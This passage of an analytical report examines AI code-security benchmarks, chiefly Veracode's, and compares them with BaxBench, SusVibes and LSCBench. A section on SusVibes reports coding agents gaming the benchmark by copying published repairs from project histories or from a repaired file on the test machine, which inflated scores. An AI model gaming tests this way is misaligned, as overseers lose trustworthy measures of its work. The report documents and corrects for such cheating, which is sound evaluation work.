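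- GPT-5.5's lead over the six models at 50–53% is 12 to 14 tasks. It is probably real, unless the weaker models passed ten or more tasks that GPT-5.5 failed.
- Anthropic's rise from 49% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 73% for Opus 5.5 is about 19 tasks. If Veracode still used the same 80 tasks in October 2026, this would meet the standard even with the most unfavourable overlap.

The order within the July cluster means very little. Veracode's press release singles out Qwen3.7-max as last, but that model was at most two tasks behind the other five in the cluster.

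Many of the differences between the October 2025 scores mean little. Without OpenAI's five reasoning models from August 2025, the other 15 scores on Veracode's list have a standard deviation of 3.8 points. Chance would produce about the same spread if all 15 models were equally safe and each had its own set of tasks. Since they shared tasks, chance should produce a smaller spread, so some of the differences are probably real, but a buyer couldn't tell which ones from the list.

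Averages over many models are steadier. The 20 scores from October 2025 averaged 56.6%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points. The average for the 11 models in July 2026 was 0.6 points lower, with a standard error of about 1.8 points. The standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so the results fit Veracode's description of stalled progress, but also a small fall or a rise of three or four points. These standard errors are only a rough guide because they assume that Veracode picked its models at random from all new releases, which it didn't.

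Testing more models doesn't make the tasks more representative, because every model answers the same 80. Those tasks cover four flaws, with pass rates from 12% to 87%. If Veracode had picked the four flaws at random from MITRE's catalogue, their average pass rate would have a standard error of about 21 percentage points. Veracode chose them deliberately, so the calculation doesn't strictly apply, but it gives an idea of how little can be inferred from the average about flaws in general.

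### Why don't the breakdowns average 56%?

With equal numbers of tasks per flaw and per language, the averages by flaw and by language should both match the overall average, as long as nearly all the answers compile. The October 2026 figures that Vonk checked don't match, and neither do those from earlier rounds:

| Snapshot | Published average | Average of the four flaws (calculated) | Average of the four languages (calculated) |
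| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2025 | 55% | 47.9% | 50.7% |
| Spring 2026 | 55% | 49.0% | 51.5% |
| July 2026 | 56% | 49.3% | Two languages not stated |
| October 2026 | 62% | 50.4% | 52.9% |

Rounding can't explain gaps this large. The July 2026 averages by speciality and by size in Veracode's infographic have the same problem, since they are all below 54%.

Unequal weights, which Vonk suggests, don't explain the gaps well. To get 56% from the July averages, weak cryptography and SQL injection would together have to count for about 59% of the total instead of half. A similar weighting would reproduce the first two averages in the table, but October would need 66%, so Veracode would have had to change the weights between rounds. Weighting the flaws differently also can't fix the comparison of coding and general-purpose models, because those averages already use overall scores.

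More likely, the breakdowns pool every model Veracode has tested, while the published average covers only recent ones. Three details from July 2026 support this.

The lowest score among the 11 models on the July leaderboard was 50%, so they can't have averaged 49.3%. If the test was balanced, the averages by flaw must include other models.

The separate averages for reasoning and other models also suggest a larger pool. If the overall average is between 51% and 52%, and reasoning models average 56% and other models 51%, then at most about a fifth of the models can be reasoning models. Rounding could raise that limit to two fifths. Such a low share would be surprising for 11 leading models from mid-2026, when most new models could reason before answering, but natural for a collection that goes back to 2023.

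Third, Veracode reports that GPT-5.5 passed 50% of the cross-site scripting tasks, against a published average of 15%. If that average described only the 11 models from July, the other ten would have to average 11.5%, even though two of them scored 62% overall.

The first report had no earlier rounds to pool, so pooling can't explain its gap. Its 55% may describe only the newest models, although Veracode presented it as the average for all of them. Veracode later said that pass rates had stayed between 45% and 55% since 2023. If the trend line never rose above 55%, the average over the whole period was probably nearer 51%, as in the breakdown by size.

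Part of the gap in 2025 might come from how Veracode handled code that didn't compile. It left a model out of a breakdown if fewer than half the model's answers in that group compiled, so an old model could be missing from the Java average but included in the Python one. This may also be why the averages by language and by flaw don't agree with each other. The rule shouldn't matter much for the newest models, whose code almost always compiles.

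If the pooling explanation is right, current models do better on the two weak flaws than the published figures suggest. With about 85% on SQL injection and weak cryptography, an overall average of 56% requires about 27% on cross-site scripting and log injection:

(85% + 27%) / 2 = 56%

That is twice the 13.5% for those two flaws in Veracode's July averages. To score 68% overall, GPT-5.5 must have scored at least 36% on them, or 51% if it scored 85% on the stronger types. According to Veracode's infographic, AI failed to prevent cross-site scripting 85% of the time, but the July leader failed in only half of those tasks.

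The flat breakdowns are also weak evidence of stagnation because they pool 160 models, and a few new ones hardly change the average. The comparison between October 2025 and July 2026 is better evidence because both averages most likely cover only recent models. Vonk reports that Veracode says the October 2026 headline needs a caveat.

Veracode says its method is consistent enough to make trends "genuinely reliable". Using the same tasks each time helps, but it isn't enough if the published figures cover different groups of models. Veracode could remove that doubt by stating which models each average includes.

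### How accurate is the scanner?

The accuracy of every score also depends on the scanner. Veracode says the scanner is highly accurate on these four flaws, but gives no error rate or outside test to support this. It checked some answers by hand to find code that passed because it didn't do the task, but it didn't report how often the scanner and a human reviewer disagreed.

Veracode's scanner probably makes some errors, since it can flag safe code that relies on a custom sanitising function or an input check. CodeQL missed some flaws in generated Go code, but it is a different tool, so we can't use its mistakes to estimate the error rate of Veracode's scanner.

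It's possible to calculate how much such errors would matter. Let *s* be the true share of safe answers, *f* the share of safe answers that the scanner wrongly flags, and *m* the share of flawed answers that it misses. An answer passes if it is safe and the scanner doesn't flag it, or if it has the flaw and the scanner misses it:

measured pass rate = s × (1 − f) + (1 − s) × m

Solving this for *s* with a measured pass rate of 56% gives these results:

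| Safe answers wrongly flagged | Flawed answers missed | True share of safe answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0% | 56% |
| 10% | 0% | 62% |
| 0% | 10% | 51% |
| 10% | 10% | 58% |
| 20% | 0% | 70% |
| 0% | 20% | 45% |

The error rates in the table are hypothetical. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out when their rates are similar, because about half the answers are safe. If one kind is much more common, the result can be off by more than the five-point difference between reasoning and other models.

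Scanner errors would affect the results for the four flaws differently. Any flawed answer the scanner missed would have counted as a pass. Models fail almost every cross-site scripting and log injection task, so the scanner can't have missed many flaws there, and the main risk is that it flagged safe code. For SQL injection and weak cryptography, where models pass most tasks, the main risk is that it missed flaws.

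Even large scanner errors wouldn't remove the difference between the two groups. If the scanner wrongly flagged half of all safe answers to the cross-site scripting and log injection tasks, the true averages would be 30% and 24%, instead of 15% and 12%. If it also missed half of all flawed answers to the other two tasks, their true averages would fall to 66% for SQL injection and 74% for weak cryptography. Models would still write safe code more than twice as often on those two tasks as on the first two.

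Comparisons between models are less sensitive to scanner errors than the scores themselves, because the scanner applies the same rules to every model. But this only helps if the models solve the tasks in similar ways. One model might call a standard encoding function, while another writes its own and gets a warning for equally safe code. If newer models write more of their own checks, the scanner could also hide some of their progress. Changes to the scanner could instead make progress look larger than it is. Veracode has corrected its list of accepted functions at least once after a customer's complaint, and it doesn't say whether it rescans old answers after such changes.

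An outside review wouldn't have to be very large. A security researcher could take 200 answers that the scanner flagged and 200 that it passed, mix them and judge each one without knowing the scanner's verdict. If 10% of the flagged answers were safe, the standard error of that estimate would be about two points. The sample should include equal numbers for each type of flaw, since a single error rate could hide a problem with one of them. Benchmarks that attack the running program don't rely on a scanner's verdicts, though they can miss flaws too.

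### Veracode's commercial interest

Veracode sells scanners and repair tools, so it benefits when people worry about AI-generated code. It promotes its products openly in the July 2026 press release, where the first recommendation is to use AI-powered tools "like Veracode Fix" and the last is to use a "Package Firewall", also a Veracode product. The community post concludes that choosing another model won't solve the security problem and that the answer is to scan the code.

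Veracode's blog post on the same report emphasizes the choice of model more, and the leaderboard supports that emphasis. A company that switched from a model with a 50% pass rate to GPT-5.5 would have 36% fewer failures on these tasks, without buying a scanner. The two posts are compatible, because GPT-5.5 would still fail about a third of the time, but the community post understates how much a better model helps.

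Veracode also published some results and caveats that run against its interest, which a company that only wanted the worst possible figures could have left out. It reported GPT-5's large improvement in 2025, although safer models compete, in a way, with a company that finds flaws. It announced the rise to 62% in October 2026 as the first meaningful gain in the series. Veracode also admitted in its first report that it hadn't tested whether the code worked, and that security instructions might have helped.

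The commercial interest matters most where outsiders can't check Veracode's choices. The company wrote the tasks, chose the flaws, owns the scanner and decides which averages to publish. It has published only one of the 80 tasks, and no data on individual answers. AI companies could train on the tasks, deliberately or not, if all of them were published, which is a good reason to withhold them. But Veracode could still let a university group inspect the material in private, or publish a table showing whether each model passed each numbered task, which would have 880 entries for July 2026.

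This benchmark can't test one of Veracode's commercial claims. According to Vonk, Veracode argued in October 2026 that a mid-priced model with Veracode's scanner does better than a top model without verification. That may well be true in practice, but the benchmark uses the same scanner for scoring, so any model that kept revising its code until the scanner found no flaws would score 100%. A fair comparison would need to score the code by some other method.

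### What is the 44% a share of?

Veracode built a choice between safe and unsafe code into every task, so the 44% is a share of tasks with a known security risk. Most functions in ordinary software don't build a database query, insert text into a page, write user input to a log or choose an encryption algorithm.

If one function in ten involved such a choice, and models failed at the same rate, about 4% of functions would have one of the four flaws. The true proportion depends on the software, and other flaws would add to it, but the example shows that the failure rate is not the share of all code that is flawed.

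Veracode often treats its test result as a failure rate for AI-generated code in general. Its spring 2026 update says that, without security guidance, "nearly half of all AI-generated code contains known security vulnerabilities". Its infographic combines the result with an estimate of how much code AI writes and concludes that "the same 44% failure rate applies to half a codebase". The test doesn't support either statement. In August, Veracode was more careful, explaining that a 15-point gain in its Python test doesn't mean that real Python applications became 15% safer, and it should apply the same caution to failure rates.

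The average also depends on weighting the four flaws equally. July's average would be 62% without log injection and 37% without weak cryptography. Neither set of three flaws would be an obviously worse test than the current four, and log injection is usually the least harmful of them. If Veracode had replaced it with another flaw that models usually avoid, the headline figure would have been much higher for the same models.

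Equal weighting also affects the leaderboard. Since models probably differ most on cross-site scripting and log injection, a high score may mainly mean that a model encodes text for web pages without being asked. This is more useful to a company that builds websites by hand than to one whose framework already does the encoding.

Veracode answers this best in its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, where it writes that a model has "a security profile, not a security score". It advises companies to test a new model on the languages and flaws that matter to them before they switch. This is good advice, and it implies that most readers should pay more attention to the scores for each type of flaw than to the average, but Veracode has published only a few of those scores for individual models.

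### Which claims survive?

The difference between the four flaws is the most reliable result. It appears in every round, it is far larger than the sampling error, and scanner error could explain it only if the scanner were extremely inaccurate.

The claim that code can compile and still be insecure is also well supported. Even if the scanner had wrongly flagged a fifth of all safe answers and missed nothing, 30% of the answers would still have had the flaw, compared with the 0.1% that didn't compile. But the study used short tasks with a built-in security choice, so it isn't evidence that nearly half of all AI-generated code is vulnerable.

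"Stalled" fairly describes recent models as a group between October 2025 and July 2026, though the data can't exclude a rise of a few points. GPT-5.5 was most likely safer than the models at 50–53%, but the ranking of models a few points apart means little.

The 56% figure is probably a decent estimate of how the 11 new models did on Veracode's tasks in July 2026, as measured by Veracode's scanner. Judging by the breakdowns, the average for all the models tested so far was closer to 52%.

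## Do other tests find the same gap?

Veracode wrote its own tasks and judged the answers with its own scanner. The other tests in this section used different tasks and different ways of judging the answers. In all of them, models wrote working code more often than secure code. The gap was larger than in Veracode's study in most of these tests, but small in one recent test.

The finding is also older than Veracode's study. In 2021, Hammond Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, for *Asleep at the Keyboard?*. About 40% of Copilot's answers to security-sensitive tasks were vulnerable, according to *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, Meta released CyberSecEval, which looks for flaws in short snippets of code. Lagonsin notes that its early results cover GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Both tests relied mainly on static analysis, while many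 newer benchmarks run the code and attack it.

### What counts as a success?

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Ninety of them do what the task asked, and 30 of those are also free of the tested flaw. Of the ten that don't work, suppose six are free of the flaw too, perhaps because they never reach the dangerous step. Researchers could score this model in three ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Score |
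| --- | --- | --- |
| Security pass rate | (30 + 6) / 100 | 36% |
| Secure-and-working rate | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Secure share of working code | 30 / 90 | 33% |

Veracode reports the security pass rate but doesn't know which answers work. Most of the benchmarks below report the share of all answers that are both secure and working, which a model can't raise by leaving out the risky part of a function. The share of working answers that are secure is the most useful figure for a programmer whose tests have just passed, because it estimates the chance that the code is also safe.

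The three scores are close together when nearly all the answers work. If 90% of the answers in Veracode's study worked, its 56% score would correspond to a secure-and-working rate between 46% and 56%. The best scores in the harder tests below are between 25% and 40%, so the choice of measure can't explain most of the difference.

### Attacking whole web applications

BaxBench (Vero et al., 2025) tests whether models can write the entire back end of a web application, the part that runs on the server. Its 392 tasks cover 28 applications, each of which models must build in 14 programming frameworks. The researchers start each program, send it ordinary requests to see whether it works, and then attack it. For a service that converts ZIP files, for example, they check whether an attacker could read a secret or overwrite files on the server.

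In early 2025 the best model, OpenAI's o1, wrote correct programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's correct programs. That is close to Veracode's 44%, probably by coincidence, because the two tests cover different flaws and Veracode's figure includes code that doesn't work.

A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, so this method avoids the false alarms of static analysis. It still misses flaws that nobody tried to exploit, so the security scores are upper limits. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler et al., 2025) checked this by having GPT-5 write new tests and attacks for the same applications, keeping an attack only if it succeeded against a vulnerable version of a program and failed against a repaired one. GPT-5's attacks matched or outdid those written by experts, which showed that the original scores were somewhat too high.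 The researchers then created 40 new applications at three levels of difficulty and found similar trends among newer models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, though even the best models had difficulty with the hardest level.

### Adding features to real projects

Many programmers now use coding agents. An agent is a model inside a program, called a harness, that lets it read a project's files, run commands and revise its work. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced SusVibes, a benchmark for coding agents.

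The researchers started with more than 20,000 security fixes in open-source software and kept the Python ones that came with new tests. For each fix, they went back to the version just before it, removed the feature that contained the flaw, and asked an agent to write that feature again. So every task is one that a human programmer once got wrong. The final version has 186 tasks covering 79 CWE types. The reference solutions average 175 lines, in projects that average 236,000 lines, so the tasks are much larger than Veracode's single functions.

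One task concerns the password check in Django, a framework for building websites. The secure version does a dummy calculation when an account has no usable password, so that every login attempt takes about the same time. Claude 4 Sonnet, running in a harness called SWE-agent, wrote a version that returned immediately in that case. It worked correctly, but an attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames exist. A scanner that traces untrusted input would probably miss this, because that input never reaches a dangerous statement.

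Zhao and colleagues tested four models from 2025 in three harnesses. Three of the results show how much the choice of measure can matter:

| Model, with SWE-agent | Works | Secure and working | Secure share of working code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.1% | 12.9% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.3% | 6.5% | 35% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the lowest secure-and-working rate of the three models but ties for the highest secure share. A weak model's secure share can be misleadingly high, because the model may solve only easy tasks that are also easy to secure. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared the models on tasks that all of them had solved. Averaged over the three harnesses, Gemini 2.5 Pro still had the highest secure share, at 30.4%, and Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest, at 18.3%.

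These scores are low even though the agents received a general reminder to consider security, which Veracode's models did not.

Endor Labs, which sells security tools for coding agents, has rerun SusVibes on new models throughout 2026. In September, *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1, running in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, produced working code for 87.2% of tasks and code that was both working and secure for 37.4%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 82.1% and 34.1% on the same measures (Haynes, 2026, *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*). In Ilya Kabanov's July rerun, slightly older models produced secure, working code for 24–36% of tasks.

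Endor Labs uses a 200-task version of SusVibes but doesn't score tasks whose security tests require details an agent is very unlikely to guess. Haynes counts 67 secure answers among Fable 5.1's 156 working ones, which implies that 179 tasks are scored. Results can differ noticeably between versions of the benchmark. For Claude Sonnet 4 with SWE-agent, Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* listed 7.8% of answers as both secure and working in February 2026, while the final paper lists 11.8%.

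### Rebuilding parts of real programs

Wu and colleagues, from the National University of Singapore and Alibaba, published a larger benchmark, LSCBench, in October 2026. They used 150 vulnerabilities, 115 from public records and 35 that security experts adapted from their companies' Java code. They made three tasks from each vulnerability by removing the affected functions, whole files, or a larger part of the project, then asked agents to write the missing code. The 450 tasks cover seven languages and 24 CWE types. The instructions describe what the code should do but never mention security. The researchers then check the agents' code with hidden tests, including attacks on the running program.

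In one task, six agents received the same instructions to rebuild a service that connects storage to a server by running a system command. All six passed all 12 functional tests. Four passed the parts of the command to the operating system as a list, which is safe. Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 joined the parts into one line of text for a shell, a program that interprets commands. A shell treats a semicolon as the end of a command, so an attacker could store a folder name such as `/data; echo hello` and run a second command on the server.

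Across all 450 tasks, the agents scored as follows:

| Model | Works | Secure and working | Secure share of working code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 25.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 27.7% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 24.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 24.5% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91.3% | 16.4% | 18.0% |

Kimi-K3 wrote working code most often and secure code least often. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was by far the worst at writing working code, but its working code was secure as often as GLM-5.3's. On 252 of the 450 tasks, none of the six agents wrote code that was both secure and working.

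Alibaba also makes Qwen3.8-Max, and the researchers used that model to help write the tests and instructions. It finished in the middle of the table, so there is no obvious sign that this helped it.

Agents can run their own code before they hand it in, which Veracode's models couldn't do, but this helped less than one might expect. In another Java task, Kimi-K3 had to import settings from uploaded files in the YAML format. It wrote 33 checks of its own, none of which used a malicious file. It found and fixed a problem with corrupt files and passed all 14 hidden functional tests. But all four hidden attacks succeeded because it had used the library's default way of reading YAML, which lets a file create almost any object in the program.

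Taking more steps per task didn't lead to more secure code. Claude Fable 5 took the fewest steps, while Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 took about twice as many and produced fewer secure answers. The harness, the tool a model runs in, seems to affect whether code works more than whether it is secure. In Endor Labs' April 2026 runs, GPT-5.5 solved 84.9% of the tasks in Cursor and 62.6% in OpenAI's Codex, but its rates for code that was both working and secure were 24.0% and 22.4%.

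Wu and colleagues also found that some models did better when they had more code to write. GPT-5.6 Sol's secure-and-working rate rose from 20.0% for functions to 30.7% for larger parts of a project. The researchers suggest that the code around a missing piece can lead an agent to repeat the old, vulnerable design. If so, Veracode's fill-in-the-function tasks might slightly understate how well models do when they start from scratch. The evidence is mixed, though. The researchers write that the rate was flat or rising for every model, but their figures show DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate falling from 22.7% to 16.0%, mainly because less of its code worked.

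### Why are the scores lower than Veracode's?

GPT-5.6 Sol is a convenient example, because it has taken three of these tests:

| Test | Works | Security pass rate | Secure and working |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veracode, August 2026 | Not tested | 70% | Not known |
| LSCBench, October 2026 | 89.1% | 25.8% | 24.7% |
| SusVibes, rerun by Endor Labs, September 2026 | 67.6% | Not stated | 20.1% |

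Even on the same measure, Sol's score in LSCBench is 44 points lower than in Veracode's test. The setups differ, since Sol worked as an agent in LSCBench, but the tasks probably explain most of the difference. Every task in SusVibes and LSCBench comes from a real vulnerability that programmers left in their software. When choosing public vulnerabilities, Wu and colleagues also favoured large projects and repairs that touched many lines. To pass, an answer had to withstand every attack, and there were about seven per vulnerability on average. Veracode's tasks are short, and half of them concern flaws that models usually avoid.

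These results measure how often agents avoid a flaw where people have already made that mistake, which is a harder test and probably a less typical one. Like Veracode's 44%, they aren't failure rates for ordinary code.

The results by flaw also differ, and LSCBench goes against what seemed to be Veracode's most reliable finding. The models Veracode tested avoided SQL injection in 83.7% of tasks in October 2026, but cross-site scripting in only 18%. In LSCBench, working code was free of SQL injection only 23.7% of the time and of cross-site scripting 34.7% of the time. These figures cover only eight SQL injection vulnerabilities and six cross-site scripting ones, so the order could easily change with other tasks. Still, the difference between the two studies' SQL injection results is too large to ignore.

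One possible reason is that real projects need more than a simple parameterised query. For example, if a visitor can choose which column to sort a table by, the program can't pass the column name through a placeholder, because placeholders only stand for values. It has to check the name against a list of permitted columns. Models may have mastered the standard fix for SQL injection but still be unreliable where it doesn't apply.

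LSCBench also covers flaws that Veracode leaves out, and models score even lower on some of them. Only 20% of working answers were secure in access control tasks, and below 1% were secure in tasks where the program could reveal private information. In tasks about memory errors, mostly in C and C++, 44% of working answers were secure. Adding access control to Veracode's test would probably lower its scores.

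### A test with a small gap

*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (October 2026) reports a result contrary to Veracode's. In one run, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 attempted 48 tasks five times each. The prompt asked the agent to check that its code compiled and behaved as specified, but did not ask for security. The code worked in 94.2% of attempts and was both secure and working in 86.7%, so about 92% of the working code was secure.

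The failures were also very consistent. The agent succeeded at least once on 42 of the 48 tasks (87.5%) and failed all five attempts at the other six. It almost never failed at the 42, because its average success rate was 86.7%, and succeeding in every attempt at those tasks would have raised it only to 87.5%.

The agent wrote insecure code for six tasks, and the researchers present the result as evidence that a capable agent is still prone to this. But the result is better evidence that a current agent can write secure code most of the time without a security instruction. The newer model may partly explain the high score, though 48 tasks is a small sample and the choice of tasks clearly has a large effect.

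The scores so far look like this side by side, with one result for each test:

| Test | What the model writes | Works | Secure share of working code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BaxBench, early 2025 | A whole back end | 62% (o1) | About half (average over models) |
| SusVibes, 2025 models | A feature in a real project | 57% (Claude 4 Sonnet) | 21% |
| SusVibes, rerun in September 2026 | A feature in a real project | 87% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 43% |
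| LSCBench, October 2026 | Functions, files or larger parts of a project | 91% (Claude Fable 5) | 28% |
| *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, October 2026 | Code for 48 specified tasks | 94% (Claude Sonnet 5.5) | 92% |

A gap appears in every row, whether the test uses a scanner, as Veracode's does, or attacks the running program. Scanner errors therefore can't be the main reason researchers keep finding it. But the gap ranges from a few points to more than 60, so none of these tests can confirm Veracode's 44%.

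### Is security improving?

Endor Labs' reruns are the best source on progress, because they use largely the same tasks for each new model. These are its results for Anthropic's models, all in Claude Code:

| Model | Date of score | Works | Secure and working | Secure share of working code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | February 2026 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | February 2026 | 68.7% | 8.4% | 12% |
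| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 78.2% | 10.6% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 76.5% | 16.8% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 20% |
| Claude Fable 5.0 | September 2026 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5 | September 2026 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |

From Sonnet 4 to Opus 4.6, the share of answers that worked rose by 33 points, but the share that were both working and secure rose by fewer than five. Endor Labs could therefore reasonably write in March 2026 that coding agents "are not getting better at writing safe code." From Opus 4.6 to Fable 5.1, the share that worked rose by nine points and the share that were both working and secure rose by 27. That second increase represents 48 more answers out of 179, far too many to be due to chance.

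OpenAI's models improved later. The secure-and-working rate in Codex stayed between 20% and 22% for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then rose to 34.1% for GPT-6 Astra. The only comparison for Google is an older one by Zhao and colleagues, and it is less encouraging. Gemini 3 Pro solved far more tasks than Gemini 2.5 Pro in all three harnesses. But on the tasks that all the models solved, only 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's answers were secure on average, compared with 30.4% for the older model.

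Part of any improvement on SusVibes could come from memory, because the original repairs are public and a model may have seen them in training. In *Recall, not reasoning*, Compagna (2026) describes agents that reproduced long comments from the original repair word for word, and one that copied a repaired version it found elsewhere on the test machine. Compagna and Wang (2026) report that agents had earlier recovered repairs from the projects' version histories, which inflated scores by up to 42 times.

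Endor Labs now disqualifies such answers, using a language model to decide which ones count as cheating. In June 2026, a review that disqualified cheating answers and corrected some scoring errors cut the secure-and-working rate of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from 23.5% to 14.5%. In July, *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (Compagna, 2026) reported that 70.9% of answers worked and 23.5% were both secure and working, with no confirmed cheating. By September, both figures had fallen by about three points, or six tasks each, so Endor Labs had probably disqualified six secure answers since July.

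The rise doesn't depend on these decisions, but the ranking does. If memorised answers count, Fable 5.0 scores 31.8%, Fable 5.1 41.3% and Opus 5 46.4%, which puts Opus 5 first. A memorised fix still repairs the code, so these higher figures may be fair for someone working on well-known open-source code. The lower figures are a better guide for a company's private software, which the model has never seen.

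The timing fits Veracode's test, in which Anthropic's scores also began to rise after Claude 4.6. In two tests with different tasks and judges, then, Anthropic's models began writing safer code in the first half of 2026, while Veracode's average was still flat.

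## Why do capable models write insecure code, and what reduces it?

Models do much better at security when they are asked to look for flaws. Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) tests whether models can find and patch security bugs, and in November GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.3% and Kimi K3 75.2%. In LSCBench, the same two models wrote secure, working code for only 24.7% and 16.4% of tasks. The benchmarks use different tasks, so the exact gaps don't mean much, but a general ignorance of security can't explain gaps this large.

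According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos turned flaws it had found in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks, while Anthropic's previous flagship managed two. The article adds that nobody outside Anthropic knows how often Mythos flagged harmless code.

There are three main explanations for why this skill doesn't carry over to the code models write themselves. Models may have learned from insecure examples, their developers may have rewarded them only for code that works, or the models may know how to write secure code but rarely do so unless asked.

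### Insecure examples in the training data

Models learn to program largely from public code, so common mistakes in that code can become a model's default. *Eradicating the Unseen* (2025) tested this with path traversal, in which a visitor supplies a filename that leads outside the permitted folder. The researchers found one vulnerable pattern many times in public projects, then asked popular chatbots for the same kind of program and attacked the results. Of the 80 answers, 76 were vulnerable. When the researchers asked for secure code from the start, 56 of 80 were still vulnerable.

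*Broken by Default* (2026) describes a similar habit in C. C programs often calculate how much memory they need by multiplying the number of items by the size of each. On a system that stores the result as a 32-bit number, 1,073,741,825 items of four bytes each need 4,294,967,300 bytes. That number is too large to store, so the result overflows and wraps around to 4. The program then reserves four bytes and writes far past the end of them. Most C code on the internet doesn't guard against this, and neither did the models' code. Even an explicit instruction to prevent overflows had no measurable effect on these tasks.

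Both studies show that models make the mistakes people make, but insecure training data may not be the cause. The unsafe version is often the shortest, so a model might produce it even if its training data contained few examples. A better test is to train two models on different data. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia (2025) used a static analysis tool to remove functions with detectable flaws from a collection of Python code, then compared a model trained on the cleaned collection with one trained on the original. Xia concluded that secure training data is important, but that models and evaluation methods also need improvement.

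The training data also contain plenty of secure code. In Endor Labs' reruns of SusVibes, Compagna attributed 137 of 182 confirmed cheating cases to models recalling a published repair from training. Models had sometimes memorised the repair well enough to reproduce its comments, but they still wrote insecure code for most other tasks. The number of insecure examples probably matters more than whether the model has ever seen a secure one.

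Insecure code in the prompt seems to have less influence than insecure code in training. *SoK* (2025), a review that includes its own experiments, gave models either a vulnerable example or a repaired one before asking for code. The repaired examples did not lead to fewer flaws. Each model got only one example, though, which is very different from working in a large project where every file repeats the same insecure pattern.

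### Rewards for code that works

After a model learns from existing code, its developer usually trains it further with reinforcement learning. The developer has the model attempt many tasks, scores the answers automatically, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For programming, a common score is the share of tests the code passes.

In Veracode's user ID example, the unsafe query and the parameterised one would both pass any test that requests an ordinary ID. They would get the same score, so this training won't correct a model that already tends to write the unsafe one. A security check can also lower the score. If the model's code blocks quotation marks to prevent SQL injection, it will fail any test that searches for the surname O'Brien.

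*Cybersecurity Risks of AI Generated Code*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, also argues that most benchmarks measure whether code works, and that this may encourage companies to treat security as less important during training.

The evidence for this explanation is mostly indirect, because AI companies publish little about the rewards they use in training. But the explanation fits the way models have developed. Of the models tested in LSCBench, Kimi-K3 wrote working code most often and secure code least often. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* followed 32 models from seven families over three generations, and found that the newest proprietary models made memory and integer mistakes that their predecessors had avoided. Companies would probably have noticed these mistakes if they had tested each new model for security as thoroughly as for function.

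The same study found that the newest models in every family produced more code that was both working and secure than the first generation did. This isn't strong evidence against the explanation, because a model that fails less often will usually produce more working code of every kind, including secure code.

### Knowledge that models don't use

Some models write much safer code when the prompt asks for security, which is the clearest sign that they know more about security than they normally use. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) reports that recent frontier models wrote safe code 21.8% of the time by default and 84.3% of the time when asked for secure code. The request didn't explain any flaw or how to prevent it, so the models must already have known enough to write most of the safe versions.

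Models can also recognise many of their own mistakes. In *Broken by Default*, five models reviewed their own vulnerable code and detected 70 of 89 flaws, or 78.7%. GPT-4o found 12 of its 18, and Mistral Large found all 17 of its own. The test didn't measure false alarms because it included only vulnerable code, so a model that called everything insecure would get a perfect score.

*SoK* (2026), a review of research on secure code generation, points out that most tests judge only the finished code, not the model's security knowledge. It proposes measuring three things separately: whether the model recognises the right practice, whether its code works and blocks an attack, and whether the code contains a suitable defence. This would help distinguish a model that doesn't know about a risk from one that knows and does nothing about it.

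*SecReason* (2026) searched the intermediate text of reasoning models for words beginning with "secur" or "vulnerab". On one benchmark, between 13.2% and 35.6% of each model's working answers failed the security tests. The reasoning behind 16.7% to 66.7% of the insecure answers mentioned security. Some of those mentions may have had nothing to do with the flaw, so they don't prove that the model noticed it.

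SecReason also found that models draft the code early in their reasoning. Thinking about security after that would help only if the model revised the draft. The researchers' solution is a detector that identifies the flaw while the model is still reasoning, so the model can fix the code before answering.

*Decalage* (2026) tested four small coding models with and without a security instruction. The instruction more than doubled the share of their reasoning that dealt with threats, input checks and resource handling. The code changed much less, and the reasoning often mentioned checks that a text search couldn't find in the program. The search could have missed checks written in an unexpected way, but the result is still a good reason not to judge code by the explanation that comes with it.

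Even strong models miss a lot when they review code. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a test by the company Echo in which Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 each searched the same three open-source projects. Echo reduced their 446 reports to 121 distinct potential issues. Only one of these was reported by all three models, and 100 were reported by only one model. Finding some flaws in a large project is therefore much easier than finding all of them. A model has to avoid every flaw to write secure code, so a high score for finding flaws somewhat overstates how secure its own code is likely to be.

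### Kabanov's experiment

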